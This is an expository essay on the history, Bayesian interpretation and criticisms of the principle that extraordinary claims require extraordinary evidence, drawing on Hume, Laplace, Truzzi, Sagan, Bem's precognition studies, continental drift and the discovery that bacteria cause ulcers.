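# Objections to "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence": vagueness, gatekeeping and selective use

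## What the standard says and how it is supposed to work

"Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" is a rule of thumb for deciding when to believe a surprising claim. The American astronomer Carl Sagan made the phrase famous in his book *Broca's Brain* (1979) and his television series *Cosmos* (1980), so people often call it the Sagan standard. Some writers shorten it to ECREE. The idea is that the less likely a claim seems beforehand, the stronger the evidence a person should want before believing it.

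Skeptics, meaning people who investigate and criticise claims about telepathy, alien visits and the like, use the standard most, but working scientists also use it in disputes with each other. Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, gives the example of geologists who raised it against the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid impact cooled the Earth about 12,900 years ago. Defenders of the standard regard it as little more than common sense. Critics, including Deming, think that it is too vague to apply and that scientists misuse it to suppress new ideas.

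### Origins of the wording

The wording is more than 250 years older than Sagan's use of it. O'Toole (2021), in *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence*, traced it to 1708, when Benjamin Bayly wrote that certain "very extraordinary" matters would "require a very extraordinary proof". In 1740 Arthur Ashley Sykes wrote that every man had the right to demand "extraordinary evidence for any extraordinary fact".

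The best-known argument for the rule comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In his essay "Of Miracles" (1748), he asked how far testimony can establish a miracle. He held that people trust witnesses because experience has taught them that witnesses are usually right. But experience has also taught them how nature usually behaves. When a witness reports something that goes against the ordinary course of nature, the two kinds of experience conflict, and the testimony loses force "in proportion as the fact is more or less unusual". Skepticblog's *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (2012) quotes that passage alongside Hume's maxim that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". On Deming's reading, Hume also had a precise meaning for "extraordinary", which Sagan did not adopt.

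The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace put the point in terms of probability. He wrote in 1810, and again a few years later in his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, that the more extraordinary an event is, the stronger the proof it needs. His reason was that witnesses can lie or make mistakes, and the less probable the event, the more probable it is that a report of it is a lie or a mistake. One of his examples was an urn that holds a million balls, all white except one black. Someone draws a ball and puts it back a million times, while a witness who gets the colour wrong once in a hundred draws calls out the results. The black ball will come up about once, but the witness will call out "black" about 10,000 times, nearly always after a white ball. So a report of the black ball is true only about once in 10,000 times, even though the witness is right 99% of the time.

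In the nineteenth century, mostly religious writers used the phrase. Skepticblog found that William Craig Brownlee used it in 1824 against Quaker prophetesses, and that the clergyman William Gordon used it in 1856 against Spiritualists, who believed that they could talk with the dead. Gordon later used it to argue for miracles, which he thought supplied the extraordinary proof that Christianity needed. A 1911 book on spirit photography contains the sentence "Extraordinary claims demand extraordinary evidence", and its author then offered the photographs as that evidence. People can therefore agree on the rule and still disagree about whether a claim has met it.

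The modern version took shape among American skeptics in the 1970s. Marcello Truzzi, a sociologist who helped found the Committee for the Scientific Investigation of Claims of the Paranormal (CSICOP), wrote in a 1975 letter to *Parapsychology Review* that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof". He compared a witness who says he saw two men shaking hands last Saturday with one who says he saw two men floating in the air. Truzzi granted that the first might be lying and the second telling the truth. Scientists still need more evidence from the second, he wrote, because accepting his report would mean rebuilding our whole picture of nature. In *On the Extraordinary* (1978), Truzzi added that claims are extraordinary to different degrees, with no sharp line between ordinary and extraordinary claims, and that the evidence should be in proportion.

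Sagan's wording, with "evidence" in place of "proof", appeared in the *Washington Post* on 16 December 1977. In *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, Mullins (2015) could find no earlier use. Truzzi said that he had coined the phrase and that Sagan had popularised it into "almost the war cry of some scoffers". Both men had ties to Cornell University and were active in the skeptics' movement, so either could have picked it up from the other. Deming thinks "proof" is the more extreme demand, since no empirical science delivers certainty. The difference in wording probably matters less than it seems to, because Truzzi's 1978 article is about how much evidence to ask for and how good it should be.

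### What Sagan wrote around the phrase

In *Broca's Brain*, the famous sentence ends a short passage about how to deal with pseudoscience. Sagan described two camps. One wanted to combat every doctrine that seemed at all pseudoscientific. The other, in which he placed himself, wanted to judge each issue on its merits while leaving the burden of proof "squarely on those who make" the proposals. The burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence for an assertion, and others need not accept the assertion if that duty isn't met. Sagan then wrote that "the extraordinary should certainly be pursued", and followed this with the line about extraordinary evidence.

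So Sagan distinguished pursuing a hypothesis, which means judging it worth further research, from accepting it as true. His rule is about acceptance. He also acted on the distinction. According to Deming, he organised scientific conferences on UFOs and on the theories of Immanuel Velikovsky, who had rewritten the history of the solar system to fit ancient myths. Deming also reports that Sagan thought Ian Stevenson's research on reincarnation deserved "further inquiry", and concludes that he must have found reincarnation plausible. That does not follow, since a person can think a question worth studying and still expect the answer to be no.

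Sagan was also uneasy about dismissal by authority. In 1975 almost two hundred scientists signed a public statement called "Objections to Astrology". Sagan refused to sign, although he saw nothing in astrology. Loxton (2015) recounts in *Carl Sagan and the Dangers of Skepticism* that Sagan found its tone authoritarian and said he would have signed a statement that set out and refuted astrology's main beliefs. He later complained that skeptics sometimes seemed to reach their conclusion before examining the evidence. In the essay *The Marriage of Skepticism and Wonder* he wanted people to test their own cherished beliefs at least as strictly as the ideas they would like to reject. Some of his contemporaries thought he fell short of this himself, and Loxton mentions complaints that he was careless and unkind in criticizing Velikovsky.

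### The defenders' reading in terms of probability

Sagan never said how to recognise an extraordinary claim or how much evidence would be enough, but his defenders have tried to. *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence* (2007), an essay from the New England Skeptical Society, informally defines a claim as extraordinary when a large body of evidence contradicts it. Anyone who wants others to accept such a claim then needs evidence at least as weighty as the evidence against it, a requirement the essay describes as "just math".

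The mathematics is Bayes's theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence comes in. Its simplest form uses odds:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are how probable the claim is, compared with its denial, before anyone counts the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which are how probable the claim is, compared with its denial, once the evidence is in. In symbols, with H for the claim and E for the evidence:

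P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 multiplies the odds of a claim by 20. If the claim started at even odds, 1 to 1, the posterior odds are 20 to 1, a probability of 20/21, or about 95%. If the claim had a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, its prior odds were 1 to 999, and the same evidence raises them to 20 to 999, a probability of about 2%.

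The second result surprises many people, but counting cases helps explain it. If one of a thousand claims is true, and a test passes every true claim and one in twenty false ones, then the true claim will pass along with about 50 of the 999 false ones. Someone who knows only that a claim has passed should therefore give it roughly one chance in 51 of being true.

| Prior probability | Prior odds | Probability after evidence with a ratio of 20 | Ratio needed to reach 95% |
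|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | 95% | 19 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 | 69% | 171 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | 17% | 1,881 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | 2% | 18,981 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 to 999,999 | 0.002% | about 19 million |

Secular Frontier's *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (ECREE), Part 1* defines the "extraordinary claim" in Sagan's sentence as one that is extremely improbable given background knowledge alone. Extraordinary evidence is then evidence strong enough to make up for that improbability.

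On this reading, the evidence need not be of any special kind. Three independent results, each with a ratio of 20, have a combined ratio of 8,000, which raises the probability of the 1-in-1,000 claim to about 89%. A fourth raises it above 99%. The results must be independent, because if one faulty instrument could have produced all of them, the second and third add very little to the first.

The ratio depends heavily on its denominator, the chance of getting the same evidence if the claim is false, whether through fraud, honest error, bad equipment or luck. If these would produce a given report one time in a hundred, the ratio cannot be higher than 100, however well the claim explains the report. This limit makes sense of Laplace's remark, which otherwise looks dogmatic, that some things are so extraordinary that "nothing can balance their improbability". He was right about the word of a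 single witness with a fixed rate of error, but the remark is too strong for evidence in general, because better controls and more witnesses can keep lowering the chance of error. Truzzi reported that parapsychologists, who study telepathy and similar powers, often pointed out that their controls were already stricter than those in most of experimental psychology. He thought critics should simply answer "Of course!" The odds formula supports him, since a claim with a lower prior needs evidence that error is less likely to produce.

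Pigliucci and Boudry (2013) apply the same reasoning to UFOs in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*. Given what physicists and engineers know about travel between the stars, they argue, the prior probability that aliens regularly visit the Earth is exceedingly low. Blurry photographs are far too weak to overcome it, but a televised alien visit to the United Nations would be enough. A skeptic must not set the prior at exactly zero, however, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no evidence could ever count.

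The arithmetic is hard to fault, but it needs a prior probability, and nobody can look up the prior probability of telepathy the way they can count the balls in an urn. Defenders of the standard differ on where that number should come from. Secular Frontier lets it vary from person to person, whereas Pigliucci and Boudry want it to rest on agreement among the relevant experts. They also admit that skeptics still need criteria for when a claim is extraordinary and what evidence would match it.

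### Four steps, and an objection at each

In practice, almost everyone who invokes the standard makes a series of judgments that correspond loosely to the parts of the formula, rather than calculating anything. Suppose a laboratory sends a journal a paper reporting a successful telepathy experiment.

An editor applying the standard first calls a claim extraordinary, which amounts to giving it a low prior probability. Critics object that "extraordinary" has no agreed definition, so the label may reflect only the editor's surprise.

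Next the editor decides what evidence to require, which might be a larger sample or a second laboratory repeating the result. Critics object that at this step people ask for more evidence for conclusions they dislike than for equally well-supported conclusions they welcome.

Then she reaches a verdict. The formula yields a probability but does not determine how high it must be before anyone should accept the claim, publish it or fund more research on it. These are different decisions with different consequences. Truzzi insisted that at this point "unproved" does not mean "disproved". Critics object that this step gives editors, reviewers and funders a respectable reason to reject findings that later prove right.

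Finally, the editor decides who must prove what. If she tells the laboratory to provide more data, she puts the burden of proof on the claimant, as both Sagan and Truzzi would have done. Pigliucci and Boudry attribute this burden to the claim's low prior probability, and they reject the common idea that it always falls on whoever says that something exists. But if she says that the laboratory's result was due to fraud or a faulty procedure, she makes a claim of her own. Truzzi objected that "pseudo-skeptics" make such denials but call them doubt, and so never have to prove anything.

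## The charge that "extraordinary" has no definition

When Sagan introduced his rule, he was discussing levitation, astral projection, visits by alien spacecraft and the belief that razor blades stay sharp longer inside a pyramid. He didn't say what these have in common. Levitation would break known laws of physics, but a visit by an alien spacecraft need not. Deming argues that because Sagan didn't define "extraordinary claims" or "extraordinary evidence", people can call any idea the majority rejects extraordinary.

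One of Deming's examples is the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid struck Earth 12,900 years ago. The geologists who proposed it pointed to glass and carbon spherules, high levels of iridium and charred material, all in sediment of the right age. Critics still called it extraordinary and warned that "spectacular stories" use up science's credibility. Deming also cites a 2011 paper by Tressoldi, who described the rule as central to scientific method but admitted in the same paragraph that measures of extraordinary evidence are entirely subjective. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) calls the phrase "dangerously poorly-defined".

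A vague word can still be useful, as "bald" is even though nobody knows how many hairs a man must lose to qualify. Truzzi himself said that extraordinariness comes in degrees. But Deming is complaining about more than a missing cut-off. People who argue over whether a claim is extraordinary may be measuring different things, whereas those who argue over whether a man is tall at least agree that they are talking about height.

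### Rare, surprising or contrary to theory

Laplace sorted possible events into classes and called a class extraordinary if it contained very few of them. Drawing the only black ball from an urn of a million is extraordinary by this definition. But if the balls are numbered from one to a million, he thought it quite ordinary to draw number 475,813, although the chance is also one in a million. We put the black ball in a class of its own but group the numbered ball with all the others. So for Laplace a low probability was not enough, and the label depended on how people group the possibilities. Deming objects that scientists don't know what is in the urn. Nobody can count the cases in which telepathy exists and those in which it doesn't.

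Truzzi began by defining the extraordinary as the unexpected. Deming replies that this swaps one ambiguous word for another, and he quotes Truzzi's admission that surprise depends on a person's experience and background. But Truzzi added that scientists can judge much more easily whether a claim conflicts with existing theory, and should use that comparison. An adult 30 inches tall would amaze most people without contradicting any theory. A zoologist with reasons to think an animal extinct might be astonished by it, even though local people see it every week.

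Truzzi also separated the event that someone reports from the explanation they give for it. He set out the combinations in a table, shown here with his examples:

| | Ordinary explanation | Extraordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary event** | A: routine science | C: a crop fails and people blame the gods |
| **Extraordinary event** | B: a "mind-reading" horse scores well by picking up unconscious signals | D: a little green man steps out of a saucer, and people explain him as a visitor from another galaxy |

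He wanted scientists to begin in cell A by asking whether anything unusual had happened. If it had, they should look for an ordinary cause (B) and turn to extraordinary causes (D) only if the ordinary ones failed. Even then, they would have to weigh telepathy against other extraordinary explanations, such as demonic possession. He ruled out C because scientists prefer the simplest adequate explanation.

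The table helps with a current dispute about 'Oumuamua, an object from outside the solar system that astronomers observed in 2017. Its acceleration, which gravity alone could not explain, is part of the event, while the proposal that aliens built it is an explanation. A person can accept that the object accelerated this way without accepting that aliens built it. *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* (2026) argues that scientists should not dismiss such proposals as incoherent just because they are "extraordinary in cultural imagination". The paper adds that lifting the taboo doesn't settle when an anomaly deserves telescope time.

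Truzzi's definition is better than Deming allows, but Truzzi's own observations suggest that scientists don't follow it. He found that many of them thought telepathy more believable than Bigfoot, even though telepathy would upend psychology and an unknown ape would be a modest addition to zoology. One prominent critic of the paranormal thought even less of Michel Gauquelin's reported correlations between the planets and human births. Gauquelin proposed no cause for them, and they threatened no important theory in astronomy or biology. Truzzi concluded that their association with astrology counted against them. This supports Deming's suspicion that people often use the label "extraordinary" for claims that merely sound disreputable.

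### Deming's own definition

Deming instead proposes a definition he finds in Hume. A claim is extraordinary only if a massive amount of evidence directly contradicts it, and extraordinary evidence is a larger number of observations. If people have seen lead fall a million times, establishing that it can float takes "a million and one observations". A claim isn't extraordinary just because it is new. Before the first aeroplane, people had seen countless heavy objects such as stones fall, but those objects had no wings or engines, so the observations were not evidence against powered flight.

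He applies the same reasoning to cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can produce heat near room temperature. He says earlier failures count against a new trial only if the apparatus and circumstances were "identical in all respects". If even one parameter has changed, a record of a thousand to one against becomes "one-to-zero in favor of heat generation".

On this test almost no claim is extraordinary, because no two trials are identical. Someone who says that lead floats in his kitchen can point out that nobody has ever dropped lead there before. If he then reported one success, all the direct evidence would be on his side. Deming would presumably answer that wings make a great difference to flight but a change of kitchen makes none to falling lead. That is true, but we know it from physics, so he would be judging the claim against accepted theory, as Truzzi proposed.

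The requirement that trials match in every respect also undermines successful experiments. If it applies to evidence against a claim, it should apply to evidence in its favour, and then nobody could replicate a result. Deming himself calls repeatability "essential to science". It would make more sense to weight past failures by how closely they resemble the new trial, but that takes judgment, which his definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

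The definition doesn't fit Hume's text very well either. In *Of Miracles*, Hume says that a wise man weighs "opposite experiments" and deducts the smaller number from the greater, so Deming has some basis for counting. But Hume never asks for a million and one observations, and he thought that even a hundred against fifty give only a "doubtful expectation". A million and one against a million would leave a surplus of one, which establishes hardly anything.

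Hume makes a different comparison for testimony about miracles. If someone tells him that a dead man came back to life, he asks whether it is more probable that this person "should either deceive or be deceived" or that the event happened. On this test, testimony is enough if its falsehood would be a greater miracle than the event. Hume thinks that no miracle in history has had testimony this good, partly because none has had enough witnesses of undoubted good sense, learning and honesty. The number of witnesses therefore matters to him, but he does not require them to outnumber the observations to the contrary.

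Hume also used the word "extraordinary" more broadly than Deming does. His example is an Indian prince who had never seen ice and refused to believe reports of frost. The prince had never observed water in a cold climate, so he had no evidence that it doesn't freeze there. Hume therefore says that freezing was not miraculous for the prince, but he calls it "extraordinary" and says that it requires "a pretty strong testimony". So Deming applies Hume's definition of a miracle to a word that Hume also used for the merely unfamiliar.

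A long record of contrary cases still matters. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* puts the probability of an event that has failed to occur *n* times at 1/(*n* + 2), so after a million pieces of lead have fallen, the chance that the next will float is about one in a million. The amount of testimony needed to overcome this prior probability depends on how likely a witness was to make that particular claim in error.

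### The lottery objection

William Lane Craig, a philosopher who defends belief in miracles, thinks the standard fails even for everyday events. In *Do Extraordinary Events Require Extraordinary Evidence*, he describes hearing on the evening news that a particular person in South Carolina had won a lottery jackpot. He puts the odds against it at about 320 million to one. Yet he argues that it was perfectly reasonable to believe the report, even though a news item is not extraordinary evidence.

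The odds formula shows why. Suppose a lottery draws one of *N* equally likely numbers, and a newspaper prints the right number 99% of the time. When the newspaper is wrong, it is equally likely to print any of the *N* − 1 other numbers. Today it prints your number.

- The prior odds that your number won are 1 to *N* − 1.
- If your number won, the chance that the paper prints it is 0.99.
- If your number lost, the paper has to make a mistake and also hit on your number out of all the wrong ones. The chance of that is 0.01/(*N* − 1).
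- The likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.01/(*N* − 1), which comes to 99(*N* − 1).
- The posterior odds are 1/(*N* − 1) × 99(*N* − 1) = 99, or 99 to 1.

A bigger lottery makes your win less probable beforehand, but it makes a mistaken report of your win less probable by the same factor, so the size of the lottery cancels out. With 320 million numbers, the likelihood ratio is about 32 billion. By that measure, the newspaper's report is extremely strong evidence, though the newspaper is ordinary in every other way.

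Laplace had worked through the same problem two centuries earlier. In his version the prior is one in a thousand and the witness is right nine times out of ten. What varies is where the witness's errors go:

| What the witness reports | Chance of this report if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number 79 came up out of 1,000, and he has no reason to favour it | 1 in 9,990 | 8,991 | 90% |
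| Number 79 came up, but he has money on it and names it in one false report out of nine | 1 in 90 | 81 | 7.5% |
| The one odd-coloured ball came up out of 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 9 | 0.9% |

The witness who reports the odd-coloured ball does badly because whenever he is wrong about one of the other 999 balls, he reports the odd colour. In *Do extraordinary claims really require extraordinary evidence?*, Weinberg imagines an employee called Homer, 98% of whose late arrivals are caused by traffic and 2% by alien abduction. Homer reports the true cause 95% of the time, but only 19 in every 68 of his alien stories are true, because he blames aliens whenever he misreports a traffic delay.

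Craig is therefore right that an improbable event doesn't always need an unusual kind or quantity of evidence. He concludes that the standard is false if "extraordinary" means enormous or unusual. He quotes Lydia McGrew's verdict that the standard is "trivially true" if the word only means that the evidence is much more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. Secular Frontier's *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (ECREE), Part 2* replies that defenders meant the second meaning all along, since the chance of getting the evidence if the claim is false is already part of Bayes's theorem.

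That reply works, but it means accepting that the standard is trivial in McGrew's sense. This is only a minor problem, because people can easily overlook a simple consequence of probability theory, as Homer's manager would if she took his 95% accuracy as a reason to believe in the aliens. The lottery example also doesn't help Craig's case for miracles, because it doesn't show how easily a false report of a miracle might arise.

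The calculation also greatly weakens Deming's demand for a definition. Secular Frontier notes that people can set the cut-off for an "extraordinary" claim at any probability they like without changing the calculation. Weinberg likewise sets aside novelty and complexity and takes the word to mean implausible. His more careful version of the rule is that the strength of the evidence should rise with the implausibility of the claim. That version doesn't require a cut-off or two types of evidence, which Deming rightly says science doesn't have, but somebody still has to judge how implausible the claim is.

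### Who sets the prior?

Secular Frontier gives the example of a healing that believers credit to the Virgin Mary. People who reject the supernatural will find it very improbable, while Catholics may not. The formula doesn't settle who is right, so the argument over the word "extraordinary" can become an argument over what probability to assign.

The number need not be arbitrary, though. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) estimates the probability of a physics theory in which every known type of particle has an undiscovered partner. It starts at 1 to 3%, before any argument for or against the theory, then adjusts for the theoretical arguments and the evidence of dark matter. It does this for three imaginary physicists who weigh these considerations differently, and the most skeptical arrives at 5%. They still disagree, but each can see which argument the others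 find weak.

Priors can also change without a discovery. In *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021), an astronomer recalls once thinking it almost impossible that an earlier technological species had lived on Earth, assuming it would have left obvious traces. The astronomer still thinks it improbable, but no longer puts the probability very close to zero.

Extreme priors are more troublesome, even when they aren't zero. *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (2023) allows very strong priors when a lot of earlier data supports them, and says that whether they are appropriate depends on the problem. In 2011, psychologists argued publicly about which priors were appropriate for precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events.

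### The dispute over Bem's experiments

The psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. In the first, 100 people guessed whether a picture would appear on the left or right of a screen. For erotic pictures, they guessed correctly 53.1% of the time, significantly better than chance. Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results.

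In *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011) set the prior probability of precognition at 10⁻²⁰, a figure they offered as an illustration and not a precise measure of their beliefs. They chose a very low prior because nobody knows of a mechanism for precognition and because casinos make money. A gambler who could guess red or black at roulette as well as Bem's participants guessed the pictures, starting with €100 and betting €10 at a time, would have a 48.6% chance of reaching €1 million. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19, which they counted as strong, would raise the probability of precognition only to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

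Their main analysis did not use this number. They calculated a Bayes factor, the likelihood ratio for two competing hypotheses, for each of ten tests in Bem's paper. One test gave "substantial" evidence for precognition, three gave substantial evidence against it, and the other six gave very little evidence either way.

Bem, Utts and Johnson replied in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?* that this analysis depended on a second, less visible prior. To work out how probable the data are if precognition exists, a statistician has to specify how large the effect might be. Wagenmakers and colleagues had used a default distribution, which gave a 57% probability to effects of 0.8 standard deviations or more. Effects in psychology are typically 0.2 to 0.3, and the average in Bem's experiments was 0.22. If a hypothesis mostly predicts large effects, a small observed effect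 will count against it, even if that effect is real.

Bem and colleagues instead assumed a 90% chance that any real effect would be no larger than 0.5. They then multiplied together the Bayes factors for the nine experiments. For the same data, the combined factor was 13,669 in favour of precognition under their assumption and 0.632, slightly against it, under the default distribution.

Putting both factors into the odds formula with different starting points shows how far the verdict depended on each prior:

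| Probability of precognition beforehand | After a factor of 0.632 | After a factor of 13,669 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 39% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.06% | 93% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00006% | 1.3% |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 6 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The assumed effect size determines whether the experiments are evidence for precognition. Someone who gives precognition a prior probability of one in a thousand ends up either nearly certain it is false or fairly confident it is real, depending on that assumption, but the assumption makes no practical difference to someone who starts at 10⁻²⁰.

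On effect sizes, Bem and colleagues seem to have the better argument, since nobody expected precognition to be as strong as the default distribution implied. But a better prior does not fix a badly conducted test, and Wagenmakers and colleagues had also objected that Bem's work was partly exploratory. The first experiment, for instance, used erotic, neutral, negative, positive and romantic pictures, and only the erotic ones showed an effect. If researchers look at many results and emphasise the successful ones, a factor of 13,669 overstates the evidence. Bem and colleagues answered that four of the nine experiments replicated others in the set. Wagenmakers still stood by the original analysis in *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, published on Bayesian Spectacles.

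Bem and colleagues also complained that an extreme skeptic can choose a prior so low that no realistic evidence could overcome it. Wagenmakers and colleagues had tried to show that realistic evidence could overcome theirs. They calculated that about 2,000 participants performing as well as those in Bem's first experiment would produce a Bayes factor of around 10²⁴ in favour of precognition, enough to overcome even a prior of 10⁻²⁰. But the calculation assumes a perfectly conducted experiment and compares precognition only with luck. If there is even a one-in-a-million chance that fraud or a hidden fault would produce the same results, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed a million. Starting from that prior, the probability of precognition then stays below one in a hundred trillion however many people take part.

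## The charge that the standard keeps out correct discoveries

Few scientists would start from a probability as low as 10⁻²⁰. But a claim with a more ordinary low prior can also continue to seem improbable, because people may never collect the evidence that could change that. If funders and editors label a claim extraordinary, they give it low priority. Few people then work on it, so little evidence comes in, and ten years later it looks just as extraordinary as before.

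In *Zetetic Ruminations on Skepticism and Anomalies in Science* (1987), Truzzi granted that science works roughly like this, since scientists ignore unproved claims and "as a practical matter, an unproved fact is a non-fact". He didn't think this was unfair in itself, because scientists have a right to set their own priorities and can ignore a weak claim without needing to discredit the person who makes it.

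Truzzi did see a trap for the claimant, though. Someone who reports an anomaly, a fact that accepted theory doesn't explain, can lower the demand for proof by claiming less. A parapsychologist could report only that people guessed cards better than chance, without claiming telepathy. But such a modest claim looks unimportant and gets low priority. To win attention and money, the claimant has to stress how revolutionary the finding would be, and then critics ask for more proof. Truzzi thought this often drove claimants to seek support from the public or from occultists, which made scientists even more hostile. He wanted critics to examine the strongest evidence for the least ambitious version of a claim, however the claimant had presented it.

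The usual examples of correct ideas that experts rejected are continental drift and the bacterial theory of ulcers. Both concern the reasoning behind the Sagan standard, not the phrase itself. Most geologists rejected drift decades before Truzzi and Sagan made the phrase popular. The phrase was already familiar when ulcer specialists first heard about the bacteria in 1983, but the claim that they invoked it would need a named example.

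### Continental drift

The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass, which broke up and drifted apart. In a chapter of *Epistemic Evaluation in the Context of Pursuit* written with Erik Weber, Šešelja reviews Wegener's evidence. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and mountain chains and coal beds seem to continue on the other side of the Atlantic. Similar earthworms and snails appeared on both sides of oceans they couldn't cross. Glaciers had left deposits in South Africa and Australia at a time when other regions were warm, so global cooling couldn't explain the ice.

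The rival theories had serious problems too. One held that the continents and oceans had never moved, which left the similarities unexplained. The other held that sunken land had once joined the continents, but geologists had good evidence that continents are made of lighter rock than the ocean floor and so couldn't sink through it.

Wegener's weak point was the mechanism. He suggested that the Earth's rotation and the pull of the Sun and Moon drove the continents through the ocean floor, but these forces were too weak by a factor of nearly a million. He also tried to measure whether Greenland was moving, but his results fell within the margin of error. He died on an expedition there in 1930.

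In the late 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed a better mechanism. He argued that heat from radioactive elements in the Earth's interior drives slow convection currents beneath the crust, which carry the continents along. Harold Jeffreys, one of the fiercest opponents of drift, conceded that Holmes had made it "physically possible", though he still thought it very implausible. Meanwhile the Carnegie Institution of Washington had funded Alexander du Toit, an expert on South African geology, to study the rocks of South America. He found that some formations resembled those across the Atlantic more closely than nearer ones on their own continent.

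Hardly anyone discussed drift in the 1940s, partly because the war occupied many American geologists. There was also contempt for the idea, and in 1944 Bailey Willis called it a fairy tale in the title of an article. The revival came from studies of the magnetism that old rocks preserve and from surveys of the seafloor. In the early 1960s Harry Hess proposed that new seafloor wells up at ocean ridges, spreads outwards and sinks back at deep trenches. On his account the continents move with the crust instead of ploughing through it, so the old objection that the forces were too weak no longer applied. Šešelja and Weber say that drift then became the dominant theory very quickly.

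### Was it irrational to reject drift?

Šešelja and Weber think that geologists were right not to accept Wegener's theory when it first appeared, but that some were irrational to dismiss it as unworthy of further research. Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, doubts that evidence alone can explain either the rejection or the later acceptance. He points out that people had been proposing versions of drift since the mapmaker Abraham Ortelius in 1596. He sees the dispute as part of a much older conflict between people who thought the Earth was essentially stable and people who thought it was always changing.

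Weber and Šešelja replied in 2020 that scientists had a positive reason to oppose Wegener, since accepted physics made his theory implausible. The theory geologists accepted in the 1960s was Hess's, which differed from Wegener's in crucial respects. Pellegrini (2022), in *About the Reaction to Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, answered that Weber and Šešelja were judging the two theories with hindsight and assuming that geologists at the time had judged them the same way. At a Royal Society symposium in 1964, several distinguished scientists still rejected Hess's theory. A survey published in 1978 showed little connection between how well geologists knew the new literature and whether they accepted drift. Pellegrini thinks that supporters of a changing Earth won largely because they gained decisive positions in the universities around the 1970s.

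His evidence counts against the story that every geologist accepted the theory once Hess published. But some geologists waited until tests had confirmed the theory's new predictions, which may be one reason experts still disagreed in 1964. The survey is also better evidence about why geologists changed their minds than about whether they had good reasons to. If Pellegrini is right about the causes, a demand for strong evidence was not the main thing keeping the theory out, so drift is a weaker example against the Sagan standard.

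Fano and Macchia, in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, tried to settle the matter with Bayes's theorem. They gave drift a prior probability of only 5%, partly because the theory was so speculative. They then estimated how probable each kind of evidence was if the continents had moved and if they hadn't:

| Evidence available in the early 1930s | Probability if continents moved | Probability if they did not | Likelihood ratio |
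|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of past climates that don't suit the present location | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Matching fossils | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Matching rocks | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Fit of the coastlines | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 |
| No direct evidence of movement | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| American data that suited a rival model of the crust | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 |

The product of the ratios is 81, which raises the odds of drift from 1 to 19 before the evidence to 81 to 19 after it, a probability of 81%. Fano and Macchia conclude that it was not rational to reject drift.

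This conclusion is sensitive to the assumptions behind it. With a prior of 1%, the same evidence gives a probability of only 45%. The calculation also treats the six kinds of evidence as independent, although believers in sunken land used it to explain both the fossils and the rocks. If these two count as one item, the combined ratio falls from 81 to 9, and the probability falls to 32% with the original prior. A geologist who arrived at that figure would have had good reason to withhold acceptance of drift and to want it investigated.

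### Bacteria and ulcers

In the early 1980s most specialists blamed too much acid for peptic ulcers, which are sores in the stomach or the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. They also thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard, 1997) describes how two Australian doctors, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, changed specialists' minds. Warren had noticed spiral bacteria in stomach samples in 1979. He and Marshall then studied 100 patients and found the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in all 13 who had duodenal ulcers. In January 1983 Marshall submitted a report for the Australian Gastroenterology Society's meeting. The society accepted 59 of 67 submissions but rejected his.

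The rejection did not keep his work out of print for long, since *The Lancet* published the pair's first letters that year and their full study in 1984. Thagard also thinks the early disbelief was reasonable. Drugs that reduce acid healed ulcers, and contamination could have explained the bacteria. Data from 13 infected patients also couldn't show whether the bacterium caused ulcers or ulcers made it easier for the bacterium to settle in. Marshall and Warren admitted in their paper that this kind of study couldn't prove cause and effect.

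Marshall, Warren and their collaborators tested whether killing the bacteria would stop ulcers from coming back, in a trial of 100 infected patients published in 1988. Within twelve months, ulcers came back in 84% of the patients who were still infected and 21% of those who were not. Critics noticed that some patients had taken bismuth, which kills the bacterium but might also protect the stomach in other ways. Bismuth also darkens the stools, so patients could guess which treatment they were getting. In 1993 an Austrian team led by Hentschel answered the criticism by using two antibiotics without bismuth. Ulcers came back in 85% of patients who took only an acid-reducing drug and 2% of those who also took the antibiotics. In 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients.

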